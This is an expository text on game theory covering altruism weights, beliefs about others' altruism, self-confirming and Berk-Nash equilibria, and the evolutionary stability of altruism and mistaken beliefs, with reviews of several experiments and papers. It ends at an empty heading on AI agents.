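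When q is 1 or 0, this cutoff equals the threshold for the corresponding known action. Economists call the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R, "greed" and the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S, "fear". More trust (a higher q) raises the cutoff if greed is larger than fear and lowers it if fear is larger.

| Chance that Column cooperates (q) | Cutoff when R = 3, P = 1, T = 5, S = 0 | Cutoff when R = 1, P = 0, T = 2, S = −2 |
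|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In the first game, greed is 2 and fear is 1. Row gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, and her cooperation would help a cooperator less than a defector, so trust makes her less willing to cooperate. In the second game, greed is 1 and fear is 2, so trust makes her more willing. Her belief has no effect if greed and fear are equal, or if her weight is below both thresholds or above both.

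### Underrating and overrating other people

Suppose both players have a weight of 1/2, but each mistakes the other for an egoist, who will defect, or for a full altruist, who will cooperate.

| What each believes about the other | W in the first game | W in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| He is an egoist and will defect | 6 | 0 |
| He is a full altruist and will cooperate | 2 | 2 |

In the first game, the players do best when they underestimate each other's altruism. Each expects the other to defect but cooperates anyway, because cooperating helps a defector so much, and they reach the social optimum by mistake. If they learned the truth, they would be playing Chicken, and W would fall to 5 at either pure equilibrium. When they overestimate each other's altruism, both defect, because each expects the other to cooperate regardless.

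In the second game, the players do best when they overestimate each other's altruism. Each cooperates because she correctly expects the other to, even though she is wrong about how altruistic the other is.

If only one player is wrong, her mistake may lower her own payoff or the other player's. Suppose Row has a weight of 1/2 and mistakes an egoist for a full altruist. In the second game, she cooperates and gets −2, while he gets 2. If she had known he was an egoist, both would have got 0. In the first game, she defects and both get 1. If she had known, she would have cooperated and got 0, while he would have got 5, so her mistake lowers his payoff by 4.

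### When each player knows only her own weight

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player knows her own weight but has only a belief about how weights are spread among the people she might meet. Suppose first that everyone has the same correct belief. If everyone expects a share q of people to cooperate, those whose weights are above a cutoff that depends on q will cooperate. The population is in equilibrium when the share of people above the cutoff is also q.

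Hashidate's main example has R = 1, P = 0, T = 2 and S = −2, which makes the cutoff (2 − q)/(2 + q). If weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the share of people above the cutoff is 3q/(2 + q). That share is 0 when q is 0 and 1 when q is 1, so universal defection and universal cooperation are both equilibria.

However, universal defection is unstable and lasts only if everyone is certain that nobody will cooperate. For any q between 0 and 1, the actual ratio of cooperators to defectors is 1.5 times the expected ratio. If people expect 10 per cent to cooperate, 14 per cent do. If they then expect 14 per cent, 20 per cent do, and after eleven such steps the share is above 90 per cent.

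Other populations playing the same game behave differently:

| Weights spread evenly between | Average weight | Stable equilibria | Unstable equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | Nobody cooperates | None |
| 1/3 and 1 | 0.67 | Everyone cooperates | Nobody cooperates |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.6 | Nobody cooperates; everyone cooperates | Half cooperate |

In the first population, a third of people have weights below 1/3 and never cooperate. Knowing this, people with weights slightly above 1/3 don't cooperate either, which discourages people with slightly higher weights. If everyone started out expecting full cooperation, the share who cooperate would fall to 2/3, then 1/2, then 2/5, and so on towards zero. In the third population, nobody is selfish enough to start this process, and whether people cooperate depends on whether they expect more than half of the others to.

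Hashidate argues that private information about altruism can by itself create more than one equilibrium, and calls this the first demonstration of its kind. The claim is too strong, because when two players in this game know each other's weights and both weights are between 1/3 and 1, they are already in a stag hunt, which has more than one equilibrium. Private information even weakens the bad equilibrium in Hashidate's example. Two players who know that both their weights are 0.6 have a firm reason to defect if they expect defection, but in the mixed population a little trust is enough to make the people with the highest weights cooperate.

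An older paper, *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988), also takes this general approach. It analyzes contributions to a public good by people who don't know precisely how altruistic the others are, and reports that existing experiments support the model.

When greed is larger than fear, Hashidate proves that only one equilibrium exists in which everyone uses the same cutoff. With R = 5, P = 1, T = 10 and S = 0, and weights spread evenly between 1/9 and 1, the 57 per cent of people with weights above 0.49 cooperate. But they may not reach this equilibrium by learning from experience. If everyone expects the cooperation rate they saw last time, a rate of 50 per cent leads to 64 per cent, which leads back to 50 per cent. The cycle never ends because people have more reason to defect when they expect more cooperation.

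These results rest on the cutoff formula, which is sound. Hashidate's separate proposition about players who know each other's weights is wrong in places, because it makes each player's choice depend on the other's weight even where only her own matters. Suppose an egoist meets a full altruist in the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. According to the proposition, the egoist cooperates and the altruist defects, but they would do the reverse. When fear is larger than greed, it also implies that two egoists cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probability of cooperating does depend on the other's weight, but the proposition wrongly extends this pattern to weights at which neither player has a reason to randomise.

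### Disagreement and doubt

Hashidate allows people who have had different experiences to disagree about how altruistic others are. A shared error can also help a group cooperate. Suppose everyone in the second game has a weight of 0.4 but thinks that other people's weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. If each person starts from a little trust and works out how others would respond to it, she concludes that nearly everyone will cooperate, so she cooperates too. If everyone knew the true weights, each person would cooperate only if she thought the other was at least 86 per cent likely to cooperate, and mutual defection would be stable.

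From results like this, Hashidate concludes that cooperation depends on beliefs about altruism rather than on altruism itself. But a player's own altruism also matters in this game. Even with complete trust, the cutoff is 1/3, so players with lower weights defect however generous they think everyone else is.

Hashidate then considers players who doubt their own beliefs. Such a player starts with a best guess about how weights are distributed, but also considers less favourable possibilities and acts on the worst of them. A possibility counts for less the further it is from her best guess. The parameter θ measures how steep this drop is, so a high θ means that she is confident in her guess. In effect, she multiplies the likelihood of each possible weight by a factor that shrinks as the weight rises, and shrinks faster when θ is low.

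In the example with payoffs of 5, 1, 10 and 0, her best guess is that 64 per cent of people have weights above 3/7, the cutoff for a player who thinks cooperation and defection equally likely. Doubt lowers this figure to 57 per cent when θ = 20, 36 per cent when θ = 5, and 1 per cent when θ = 1. Hashidate assumes cooperation breaks down when the figure drops below half, which happens when θ is below about 10.3.

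That conclusion doesn't follow in this game, because greed is larger than fear, so distrust lowers the cutoff and makes Row more willing to cooperate. Suppose Row thinks that Column will cooperate if his weight is above 3/7. If doubt reduces the probability she assigns to his cooperating from 64 to 36 per cent, the weight she needs in order to cooperate falls from 0.56 to 0.32.

The argument holds when fear is larger. In the game with payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −2, the cutoff rises from 0.54 to 0.67 if doubt lowers the expected chance of cooperation from 60 to 40 per cent. A player with a weight of 0.6 would then stop cooperating, even if her original guess was correct.

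### What people expect in a single game

Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, measured both choices and expectations. At a Californian university, 348 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma once, with an anonymous partner and for real money. If both players defected, each got $2. If only one defected, the defector got $7 and the cooperator got $1. If both cooperated, each got $3, $4, $5 or $6, depending on the session. After choosing, each player guessed what percentage of people had cooperated, and earned $3 if the guess was within five percentage points of the truth. Another 199 people read the instructions and made the same guess without playing.

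| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Actual cooperation | Average guess, all players | Average guess, cooperators | Average guess, defectors | Average guess, non-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 32% | 47% | 28% | 46% |
| $4 | 34% | 43% | 59% | 35% | 53% |
| $5 | 51% | 48% | 65% | 30% | 56% |
| $6 | 60% | 58% | 68% | 43% | 63% |

Players overestimated cooperation by about nine points at the two lower payoffs and were close at the two higher ones. People who hadn't played guessed higher, overestimating cooperation by as much as 23 points at the lowest payoff. Their guesses also rose with the payoff, though they had made no choice that could have influenced those guesses.

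Fixed altruism weights could explain why cooperation rises. If we put the players' average guesses into the cutoff formula, the weight needed to cooperate falls from 0.49 at $3 to 0.45, 0.33 and finally 0.20 at $6. The four cooperation rates would then fit a population in which 23 per cent of people have weights above 0.49, 34 per cent above 0.45, 51 per cent above 0.33 and 60 per cent above 0.20.

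In this model, the players' growing optimism slows the rise in cooperation. If they had still expected only 32 per cent cooperation when the payoff was $5, the cutoff would have been 0.28 instead of 0.33, and more of them would have cooperated.

The model is less able to explain why people who played the same game chose differently. Greed is larger than fear at the three lower payoffs, so a person who expects more cooperation should need a higher weight to cooperate. At $6, greed and fear are both $1, so the cutoff is 0.20 whatever she expects. Yet cooperators expected much more cooperation than defectors did at every payoff, including $6. Across all four games, only one of the 24 people who expected less than 10 per cent cooperation cooperated, while all 12 who expected at least 90 per cent did.

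One explanation is that people's own choices or motives shape their guesses. An altruist may assume that others are like her, and a defector may prefer to think that everyone else defected too. Charness and colleagues found that cooperators' guesses were about 26 points higher than defectors' after accounting for the payoff and some personal characteristics. They cite Rubinstein and Salant as finding similar biases in a game of Chicken.

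Alternatively, expectations may affect choices because people's concern for others isn't a fixed weight. Under inequity aversion, a player loses g for every dollar by which she is ahead of the other player and e for every dollar by which she is behind. She cooperates if

q[g(T − S) − (T − R)] ≥ (1 − q)[e(T − S) + (P − S)].

A player like this never cooperates with someone she is sure will defect, because she would lose money and end up with less than the other player. If she would cooperate at all, she is always more willing the more likely she thinks the other player is to cooperate. In the $6 game, a person with g = 1/2 and e = 0 cooperates if she expects at least a third of people to cooperate. Inequity aversion also predicts more cooperation as R rises, so it fits both patterns in the experiment.

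Many people seem to cooperate only if they expect others to. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2010), in *The Benefit of Anonymity in Public Goods Games*, describe earlier findings that selfish people always free-ride, while others contribute if they think their peers will. They suggest that a group's success may therefore depend on how many selfish members the other members think it has.

The two explanations are compatible, and Charness and colleagues think that beliefs and choices probably influence each other. Their experiment can't separate the two effects, because they asked for guesses only after people had chosen. They cite a 2014 study by Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker that found a causal effect of beliefs on actions, using a statistical method that isolates changes in belief that have an outside cause.

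### What people expect in repeated games

When two people play each other repeatedly, one player's choice can depend on how the other's altruism will affect later rounds as well as the current one. In 1982, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed that two selfish players may cooperate until the last few rounds if each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to returning cooperation, because each gains by preserving the other's belief. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) develops a related model, in which players don't know how much their partners value mutual cooperation.

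Gill and Rosokha (2020), in *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had 394 people play 25 repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner. After every round, the game ended with probability 1/4. Each player earned 25 points if both defected and 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session, if both cooperated. A lone defector earned 50 points and a lone cooperator earned 12. At the start of each game, participants chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many people had chosen each strategy, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

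In the first game, 68 per cent of participants chose a strategy that began by defecting when mutual cooperation paid 32, compared with 30 per cent when it paid 48. Their expectations changed less than their behaviour. Participants overestimated cooperation at the lowest payoff and were nearly right at the highest. At each payoff, people who expected more cooperation tended to cooperate more.

Beliefs became more accurate with experience, but people's initial beliefs still predicted how much they cooperated throughout the experiment. People who said in a survey that they were trusting were no more optimistic or cooperative than others at first, but by the last game they expected more cooperation. Gill and Rosokha find that the trusting people responded more strongly to partners who cooperated, while less trusting people responded more strongly to partners who didn't.

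*Beliefs in Repeated Games* also finds that people tend to be too optimistic, underestimating how likely others are to use less cooperative strategies. This optimism helps explain why cooperation breaks down only slowly when everyone knows how many rounds there will be.

Even selfish players could sustain full cooperation in these games, at all three of Gill and Rosokha's payoffs, because a player who defected might lose a partner's future cooperation. An optimistic participant, who expected others to cooperate, may have thought that the others understood this, without necessarily believing that they were generous.

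### Telling beliefs from preferences

Neither experiment shows how much people misjudge one another's altruism. When people predict how often others will cooperate, they are guessing both how much those others care and what those others expect from one another. Someone could know exactly how altruistic a group is and still predict its cooperation rate wrongly, because they don't know whether its members trust one another. To measure only beliefs about altruism, researchers could ask people to predict what others give in a dictator game, where the giver doesn't need to predict anyone's action. What participants themselves give in the same game would measure their own altruism.

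Researchers can also let one player move first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the second player doesn't have to predict the first player's choice. The cutoff for q = 1 applies if she sees the first player cooperate, and the cutoff for q = 0 applies if she sees a defection. Her choice then reflects her preferences, so if she chooses differently when both move at the same time, her expectations are a likely reason.

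Experimenters could test how beliefs affect choices by telling a random half of the players how many people cooperated in earlier sessions. In the $3 game, players expected 32 per cent of people to cooperate, on average, but only 23 per cent did. If altruism weights are fixed, correcting the average guess would lower the cutoff for cooperating from 0.49 to 0.40, so more people should cooperate. Inequity-averse players should instead cooperate less if they believe the lower figure.

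The $6 game would be an even clearer test. A player with a fixed weight makes the same choice in that game whatever she expects, so if randomly raising or lowering players' expectations changed how often they cooperated, a fixed weight couldn't be the whole explanation.

Hashidate proposes testing the effect of doubt by comparing people who are equally altruistic and expect the same cooperation rate but differ in how confident they are. He predicts that the more confident people will cooperate more. By the cutoff formula, this should happen only when fear is larger than greed, and the less confident people should cooperate more when greed is larger. An experiment would therefore need to include both kinds of game.

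## Why mistaken beliefs and altruism persist

Players can remain wrong about a game even after playing it, because experience corrects a false belief only if they see something that conflicts with it. Altruists can also survive competition with selfish players, since competition removes a trait only if it lowers its holder's own payoff, and altruism does not always do so.

### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

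In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's action is best for her given her beliefs, and her beliefs correctly predict everything she observes while everyone plays this way. She may be wrong about anything she doesn't observe. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) traces the idea to Battigalli, who called it conjectural equilibrium in 1987, and to Fudenberg and Levine, who arrived at it independently in 1993.

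The selfish players who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they fear an imaginary fine see nothing that contradicts their belief. Each expects a payoff of 3 and gets 3, and since nobody defects, nobody discovers that there is no fine.

The two errors together benefit both players, but neither player gains from her own error. If she alone learned the truth, she could defect and get 5. The equilibrium is also fragile, since a single accidental defection would reveal that the fine doesn't exist.

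The mistaken helper is harder to correct. She has a weight of 1/2 and gives up 2 to do a favour worth 1 because she thinks it is worth 6. Suppose that only she can help and that she sees only her own private payoff. Helping is best for her given her beliefs, and she gets the private payoff she expects, −2. Both conditions for a self-confirming equilibrium hold, and they would still hold if she thought the favour was worth 60.

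Experimenting wouldn't reveal her mistake either. If she stopped helping for a while, she would expect a payoff of 0 and get 0. She already predicts her own payoff correctly for both actions, so she could discover the mistake only from information about the recipient.

Models of learning often assume that players can see how well they are doing. The main analysis in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016), for example, assumes that players observe at least their own actions and payoffs. A selfish player then sees the quantity she is trying to increase. But an altruist's utility also includes the recipient's payoff, so she can see her whole private payoff and still not know her utility.

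When two people do each other favours, each gets some evidence about what favours are worth. A player who thinks they are worth 6 to everyone expects to end up with 4, but gets −1. She can keep believing that they are worth 6 to the other person only if she decides that he values them more than she does.

If helpers could see how much recipients benefit, they would stop overestimating the benefit, which is the more harmful error, but they might still underestimate it. A player who thinks a favour is worth 6 when it is worth 1 does it and sees its actual value. If she thinks it is worth 1 when it is worth 6, she never does it, so she never sees the benefit.

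### Failing to learn from endless data

A player can also stay wrong about her own payoffs, even if she sees them every time and her model is right except for the numbers she has to estimate. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, give the example of an advertiser whose sales equal a baseline, plus a fixed return on each unit of spending, plus random noise. Suppose the baseline and the return are both 10, and spending x costs x²/2. Her best choice is then to set x equal to what she believes the return is.

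If she thinks the return is 8 and the baseline is 26, she spends 8 and expects sales of 26 + 64 = 90. True average sales are also 10 + 80 = 90. Her average profit is 58, although she could earn 60 by spending 10. The same thing can happen with any believed return b if she thinks the baseline is 10 + 10b − b². Her model includes the true values, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium.

She could separate the baseline from the return by varying her spending. She does vary it a little, because each sales figure changes her estimate of the return. But Kaji and colleagues prove that this variation dies out too fast for her to learn the truth. When her spending is close to its past average, she learns little about the return from the result, so her estimate hardly moves and her next choice is close to the average too. Roughly speaking, each random shock multiplies the gap between her spending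 and its past average by a factor that averages 1. Multiplying repeatedly by such factors tends to shrink the gap. For example, 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but multiplying the gap by both leaves 0.75 of it.

The theorem assumes that the noise and the player's initial beliefs follow normal distributions, that she updates by Bayes' rule, and that her action changes smoothly with her beliefs. Her action must also respond when she revises her estimates of the return and the baseline in a way that leaves her prediction unchanged. Under these conditions, for almost every true baseline and return, her estimate of the return ends up wrong with probability 1, and she could work this out in advance.

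Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 advertisers who all started with the same beliefs, centred on the truth. After 5,000 periods, 56 per cent overestimated their baseline and 44 per cent underestimated it.

The result covers only players who choose what looks best now or follow a fixed rule. A companion paper studies players who experiment in order to learn. Under some fixed rules, such as always aiming for the same predicted outcome, a player can still be very likely to learn the truth.

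The advertiser's mistake costs her money and benefits nobody else in the model. The same mathematics applies to a donor who decides how much to give and then sees how well the recipients do. If she underestimates how well they would have done without her help, she overestimates what her money achieves and gives too much.

### When none of a player's possible beliefs is true

The advertiser might have found the truth, because it was among the possibilities she considered. Esponda and Pouzo's concept also covers players who have ruled the truth out. A Berk–Nash equilibrium has two conditions:

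- Each player's strategy is best for her, given her belief.
- Her belief includes only those possibilities, among the ones she considers, that come closest to the true distribution of what she observes when everyone plays this way.

We measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible observation, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its true probability to its probability under the player's belief. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the true probabilities, and it is zero only if the two distributions match.

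If the player considers the truth possible, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium when the data single out one distribution, and a self-confirming equilibrium when other beliefs fit the data equally well. Esponda and Pouzo also show that if players update by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

He and Libgober (2020), in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, describe an investment game that can serve as an example. Two players each invest 1 or 2 units. The return on each unit is twice the total investment, plus random noise, and a player who invests 2 also pays a cost of 11. The average payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

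| | Column invests 1 | Column invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row invests 1** | 4, 4 | 6, 1 |
| **Row invests 2** | 1, 6 | 5, 5 |

Mistaken players think the return is b times the total investment, minus 12. They treat the 12 as fixed and estimate b from their results. If two of them both invest 2, the average return is 8, so they conclude that b is 5. Each then believes that cutting her investment to 1 would lower the return to 5 × 3 − 12 = 3 and her payoff from 5 to 3. In fact, her payoff would rise to 6. So both keep investing 2 and get 5 each, while two informed players would get 4 each.

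Here the false belief fits the data perfectly, because total investment never changes. Now suppose that half the population is informed and always invests 1, and that players can't tell whom they are facing. A mistaken player who invests 2 sees average returns of 6 with an informed partner and 8 with a mistaken one. No value of b fits both. If the noise is normal with constant variance, the closest fit is b = 5.36, which predicts 4.1 and 9.4. By this estimate, investing 2 gives her 2.5 on average and investing 1 gives her only 1.4, so she keeps investing 2. Her returns continue to differ from what she predicts, but every other belief she considers fits them worse.

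In this mixed population, mistaken players average 3 and informed players average 5. The mistake now benefits a player's partners at her expense.

Formenti studies players who suspect that all their models may be wrong. They meet partners from a large population and see only part of what happens. They judge each action by pessimistic scenarios, giving less weight to scenarios further from the models they take seriously. Better feedback shrinks the set of behaviours that can last. Greater aversion to uncertainty has a consistent effect on this set only when players observe their own payoffs and a further technical condition holds.

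Such suspicion could change what the mistaken helper does without correcting her belief. If she acted as if the favour might be worth only 3, she would stop helping, since −2 + 3/2 is negative. This would be right when a favour is worth 1, but she would also refuse to do a favour really worth 6.

### Correcting one outcome at a time

Learning is easier for players in misinformation games, because Varsos and colleagues assume that everyone's payoffs are announced after each round. All the players then correct their beliefs about the payoffs of the outcome that occurred and keep their other beliefs. They reach a stable point when they play only outcomes whose payoffs they already know.

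In the example of harm from misinformation, the objective game is Chicken, but Row thinks she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and Column thinks he is in a game of pure conflict. At first, Row defects and Column randomises. When Column happens to cooperate, both learn that this outcome gives Row 7 and Column 2. Column now thinks that cooperating is best for him whatever Row does, and Row still thinks that defecting is best for her whatever Column does, so Column keeps cooperating and Row keeps defecting.

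The result is an equilibrium of the objective game, with W = 9. Mutual cooperation would give 12, but both players still misjudge its payoffs. Row thinks it would give them 2 each, and Column thinks it would give her −1 and him 1. The procedure can also stop at an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the objective game. With the imaginary fine, for example, the players cooperate in the first round, learn nothing new and continue to cooperate.

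In a game with finitely many outcomes, the players can always reach a stable point, because they have only finitely many payoffs to learn. Varsos and colleagues show that an infinite game may have no stable point. Suppose Row picks a whole number x and gets 1/x, but believes that every number pays 1 more than it does. She picks 1, expecting 2, and gets 1. Every number she hasn't tried still seems to pay more than 1, so she tries 2 and gets 1/2, then tries 3 and gets 1/3, and so on forever. Her payoff falls with each new choice, and she never returns to 1, the best choice available.

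Public announcements would help the two altruists who overrate each other's favours, but not immediately. After one round, they know that exchanging favours gives each −1. Each still thinks a favour from only one of them would be worth 6, so each now wants to help if the other doesn't. If they play pure equilibria from then on, each does one more harmful favour alone before both stop. Real people would probably generalise from the first disappointment, which the procedure doesn't allow.

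### When private payoffs decide what spreads

Mistaken beliefs and altruistic preferences may become rarer even if players don't learn, because people copy those who do well and firms that lose money close. The indirect evolutionary approach models this in two steps. First, a player's preferences or beliefs determine what she does. Then her private payoff in the objective game determines how fast those preferences or beliefs spread.

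This process would remove the mistaken helper, who loses 2 on each favour and gets nothing back. It would also remove an altruist who correctly believes that her favours are worth 6, because she loses 2 on each one too, and being right about the benefit does not reduce that loss.

A preference or false belief that leads people to act against their own interests can spread only if it makes others treat them better. That can't happen when a person decides alone. In that case, as He and Libgober show, people with a correct model do at least as well in the long run as people with a wrong one, unless the data fail to identify the truth. In games, other players may respond to a player's altruism or mistakes.

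### The altruism weight that survives

Bester and Güth modeled this possibility in 1998, and the joint-effort game shows how it works. A player who chooses effort x while her partner chooses y gets x(ky + 1 − x). Suppose her altruism weight is α, his is β, and each can see the other's weight and adjust to it.

He responds to her effort x with effort y = [1 + k(1 + β)x]/2. If she raises her effort slightly, he raises his by k(1 + β)/2 times as much, and each extra unit of his effort is worth kx to her. Her indirect gain per unit of extra effort is therefore k²(1 + β)x/2.

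Her own weight leads her to choose x so that 1 + k(1 + α)y − 2x = 0. At that point, extra effort directly changes her private payoff by 1 + ky − 2x per unit, which equals −kαy. Her private payoff is highest when the direct loss equals the indirect gain:

kαy = k²(1 + β)x/2.

If everyone has the same weight, then α = β and x = y, so α = k(1 + α)/2 and

α = k/(2 − k).

With k = 1/2, the stable weight is 1/3. In a population with this weight, a newcomer with any other weight gets less than the 0.469 that the others get from one another:

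| Newcomer's weight | Her effort | Partner's effort | Her private payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.465 |
| 1/3 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.450 |

The egoist saves some effort but loses more because her partner works less. The full altruist gets more effort from her partner but works too hard to benefit from it. A weight of 1/3 therefore benefits both its holder and the group, since two egoists would get only 0.444 each.

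When k is negative, one player's effort reduces the return on the other's, and the stable weight is also negative. With k = −1/2, the stable weight is −0.2, so players are slightly spiteful. A spiteful newcomer among egoists works harder, her partner works less in response, and her payoff rises from 0.160 to 0.161. This advantage lets spite spread, but once everyone is spiteful, each player gets only 0.156, less than when all were egoists.

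The same calculation applies to false beliefs. An altruist with weight α behaves like an egoist who believes that k is k(1 + α), so the stable false belief about k is 2k/(2 − k). When k is 1/2, egoists who think it is 2/3 do as well as altruists with a weight of 1/3, so selection on private payoffs doesn't favor either one.

The weight of 1/3 is stable against newcomers with other fixed weights, but not against every newcomer. A player who chose 1 with her own kind and 3/4 with everyone else would match the residents' payoff when she met them and get a higher payoff, 0.5, when she met her own kind.

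### Traits that others can't see

All these gains depend on the partner's response to a player's weight. Suppose nobody can see anyone's weight. In a population of egoists with k = 1/2, a newcomer with a weight of 1/3 chooses 0.722, but her partner still chooses 2/3 because he takes her for an egoist. Her payoff is 0.441, less than the 0.444 the egoists get from each other, so altruism can't enter this population. In a population where everyone has a weight of 1/3, an egoist chooses 0.688 while her partner still chooses 3/4. She gets 0.473, more than the 0.469 the others get from each other, so selfishness can enter.

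Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved a general result of this kind in 2007. If players can't observe one another's preferences, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with objective payoffs. Altruistic preferences can exist in such a population only if they lead to the same kind of behaviour as selfish ones. The result assumes that players are matched at random. If altruists mostly met other altruists, altruism could be an advantage even when hidden, because they would also receive more help.

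### Biases that pay

Players can also gain from being wrong about what others are doing. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2020), each player has a bias, a rule that turns her opponent's real action into the action she thinks he is taking. In a biased-belief equilibrium, each player's action is her best reply to what she thinks the other is doing, and neither player could get a higher objective payoff by having a different bias. The main version also requires that when her opponent does more of something, a player never thinks he is doing less of it than before.

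In the joint-effort game with k = 1/2, a player who thinks her partner works a third harder than he really does chooses the same effort as an altruist with a weight of 1/3. If both players have this bias, each chooses 3/4 and gets 0.469. Neither would get a higher payoff with a different bias, because 3/4 is each player's best effort, given how the other responds to it.

In Heller and Winter's example with two competing firms, a mistaken belief helps one firm at the other's expense. Each firm chooses an output, and a firm that produces s while its rival produces t earns s(1 − s − t). If both managers predict each other correctly, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If one manager is instead convinced that the rival will produce nothing, she produces 1/2. The rival's manager sees this and cuts output to 1/4, so her firm earns 1/8. Her mistake raises her own firm's profit by 12.5% but lowers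 the rival's from 1/9 to 1/16, and their total profit falls.

Stubborn beliefs protect against this kind of exploitation. If each manager believes that the other firm will produce 1/3 whatever happens, both produce 1/3 and neither can gain by adopting a different bias. These beliefs are accurate in equilibrium but would be wrong if the other firm changed its output. Heller and Winter prove that any Nash equilibrium can persist in this way.

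They also find that wishful thinking is stable in a wide range of games. With both strategic complements and strategic substitutes, players in a biased-belief equilibrium generally believe that their opponents treat them at least as well as they actually do. With complements, this belief makes players do more for each other than their best replies require, and it rules out results worse than the worst Nash equilibrium. With substitutes, players do too little for each other. Pessimism is stable in a less common class of games, where one player's action is a complement to the other's but the other's is a substitute for hers.

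The Prisoner's Dilemma is an exception. Defecting is best whatever a player thinks the other will do, so mutual defection is the only biased-belief equilibrium outcome. The imaginary fine could sustain cooperation only because it was an error about payoffs rather than about the other player's behavior.

Heller and Winter cite experiments by Potters and Suetens, who found more cooperation with strategic complements than with substitutes. The finding fits their theory, but it doesn't show that biased beliefs are the cause, because altruism weights selected in the same way would produce a similar pattern.

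Like altruism, a bias benefits the person who has it only if others notice it and adjust. Heller and Winter suggest that people reveal their biases through their ideology, their personality or the newspapers they read. Their results still hold if opponents notice a newcomer's bias with a probability slightly below 1, and some hold at much lower probabilities.

### When a wrong model beats the truth

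A player who estimates some of the payoffs from experience may form different false beliefs in different populations. He and Libgober show that, in the investment game, the same wrong model can fail when it is rare and succeed when it is common.

| Most players are | Mistaken player's estimate of b | What happens when the two kinds meet | Informed player's average payoff | Mistaken player's average payoff |
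|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 6 | Only the mistaken player invests 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistaken | 5 | Both invest 1 | 4 | 5 |

When mistaken players are rare, they learn mostly from partners who invest 1, and they overestimate b so badly that they invest 2 even with those partners. When mistaken players are common, they learn mostly from one another. Their estimate is then less extreme, so they invest 2 with one another but only 1 with informed partners, who therefore can't exploit them. Once the error is common, it benefits both the group and its members. But selection can't explain how it became common, because the first few players to hold it do worse than everyone else.

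Other wrong models can spread even if few players hold them at first. He and Libgober construct one that resembles an illusion of control, in which players think their results depend only on their own action. Because these players don't adjust to their opponents, their opponents adjust to them. In one example, players face one of two games with equal probability. Informed players can average 0.35 with one another, but when they meet newcomers with this illusion, both sides average 0.40, so the error benefits both.

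A newcomer with a single fixed belief isn't guaranteed such an advantage. Informed players can average 0.35 while she gets at most 0.325, because the action that works in one game fails in the other. The newcomers with the illusion succeed because they learn which action works in each game, even though they misunderstand why. He and Libgober prove that, under some technical conditions, a wrong model of this kind can always invade if, in at least one of the possible games, a player would gain by committing to an action before her opponent chose.

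Whether a mistaken belief persists also depends on whom players meet. In another example, informed players get 0.25 each. Mistaken players get 0.4 when they cooperate with one another and 0.2 when they meet an informed player. They cooperate only while they hold an optimistic belief, which the data from informed opponents support and the data from their own cooperation undermine. Mistaken players therefore do better than informed ones if between 25 and about 56 per cent of their meetings are with other mistaken players. Below that range, informed players exploit them too often. Above it, the data from their own cooperation can lead them to abandon the optimistic belief and stop cooperating.

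*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, a later version of the paper, also considers people who assume that an opponent behaves the same way across several different decisions. This simplified reasoning can enter an informed population and then coexist with correct reasoning, so selection need not lead everyone to hold the same model.

### Evolving false payoffs

In *Perceptual Rationality*, Salahshour (2025) lets players' perceptions of the payoffs evolve. Players in a public goods game differ in how they perceive the cost of contributing and the benefit they get back, and they contribute if the perceived benefit is larger. Their objective payoffs determine which perceptions spread.

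In the public goods game with four players and a pot that doubles, contributing a unit costs 1 and returns 1/2 to the contributor. A player who thinks it costs 0.6 and returns 0.7 contributes. Her mistake loses her 0.5 and gains the other three players 0.5 each. If players meet at random and don't respond to one another's perceptions, selection works against her. But selection doesn't favor accurate perceptions among players who think the cost is larger than the return, because none of them contribute and so they all do equally well.

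In a second version, players also consider what the rest of the group thinks. If A is the net benefit a player perceives, B is the average perceived by the others, and s is how much she relies on them, she contributes when (1 − s)A + sB is positive. For example, if she perceives a net benefit of 0.3 and the others perceive −0.2, she contributes only if s is below 0.6.

A player's optimism can now benefit her by influencing other people. Suppose she is very optimistic but relies almost entirely on the group when deciding whether to contribute. Her optimism raises the others' estimates, but she contributes only if they are optimistic too. If she persuades one more person to contribute, she gains 0.5 and gives up nothing. Salahshour calls this strategy deceptive, although the player believes what she conveys.

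Salahshour finds that when both perceptions and reliance on others evolve, several types of player can coexist or replace one another in cycles. Some types benefit each other and some exploit others. This diversity often reduces contributions to the public good, especially when individual and group interests conflict strongly.

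## AI agents given a weight on others' welfare

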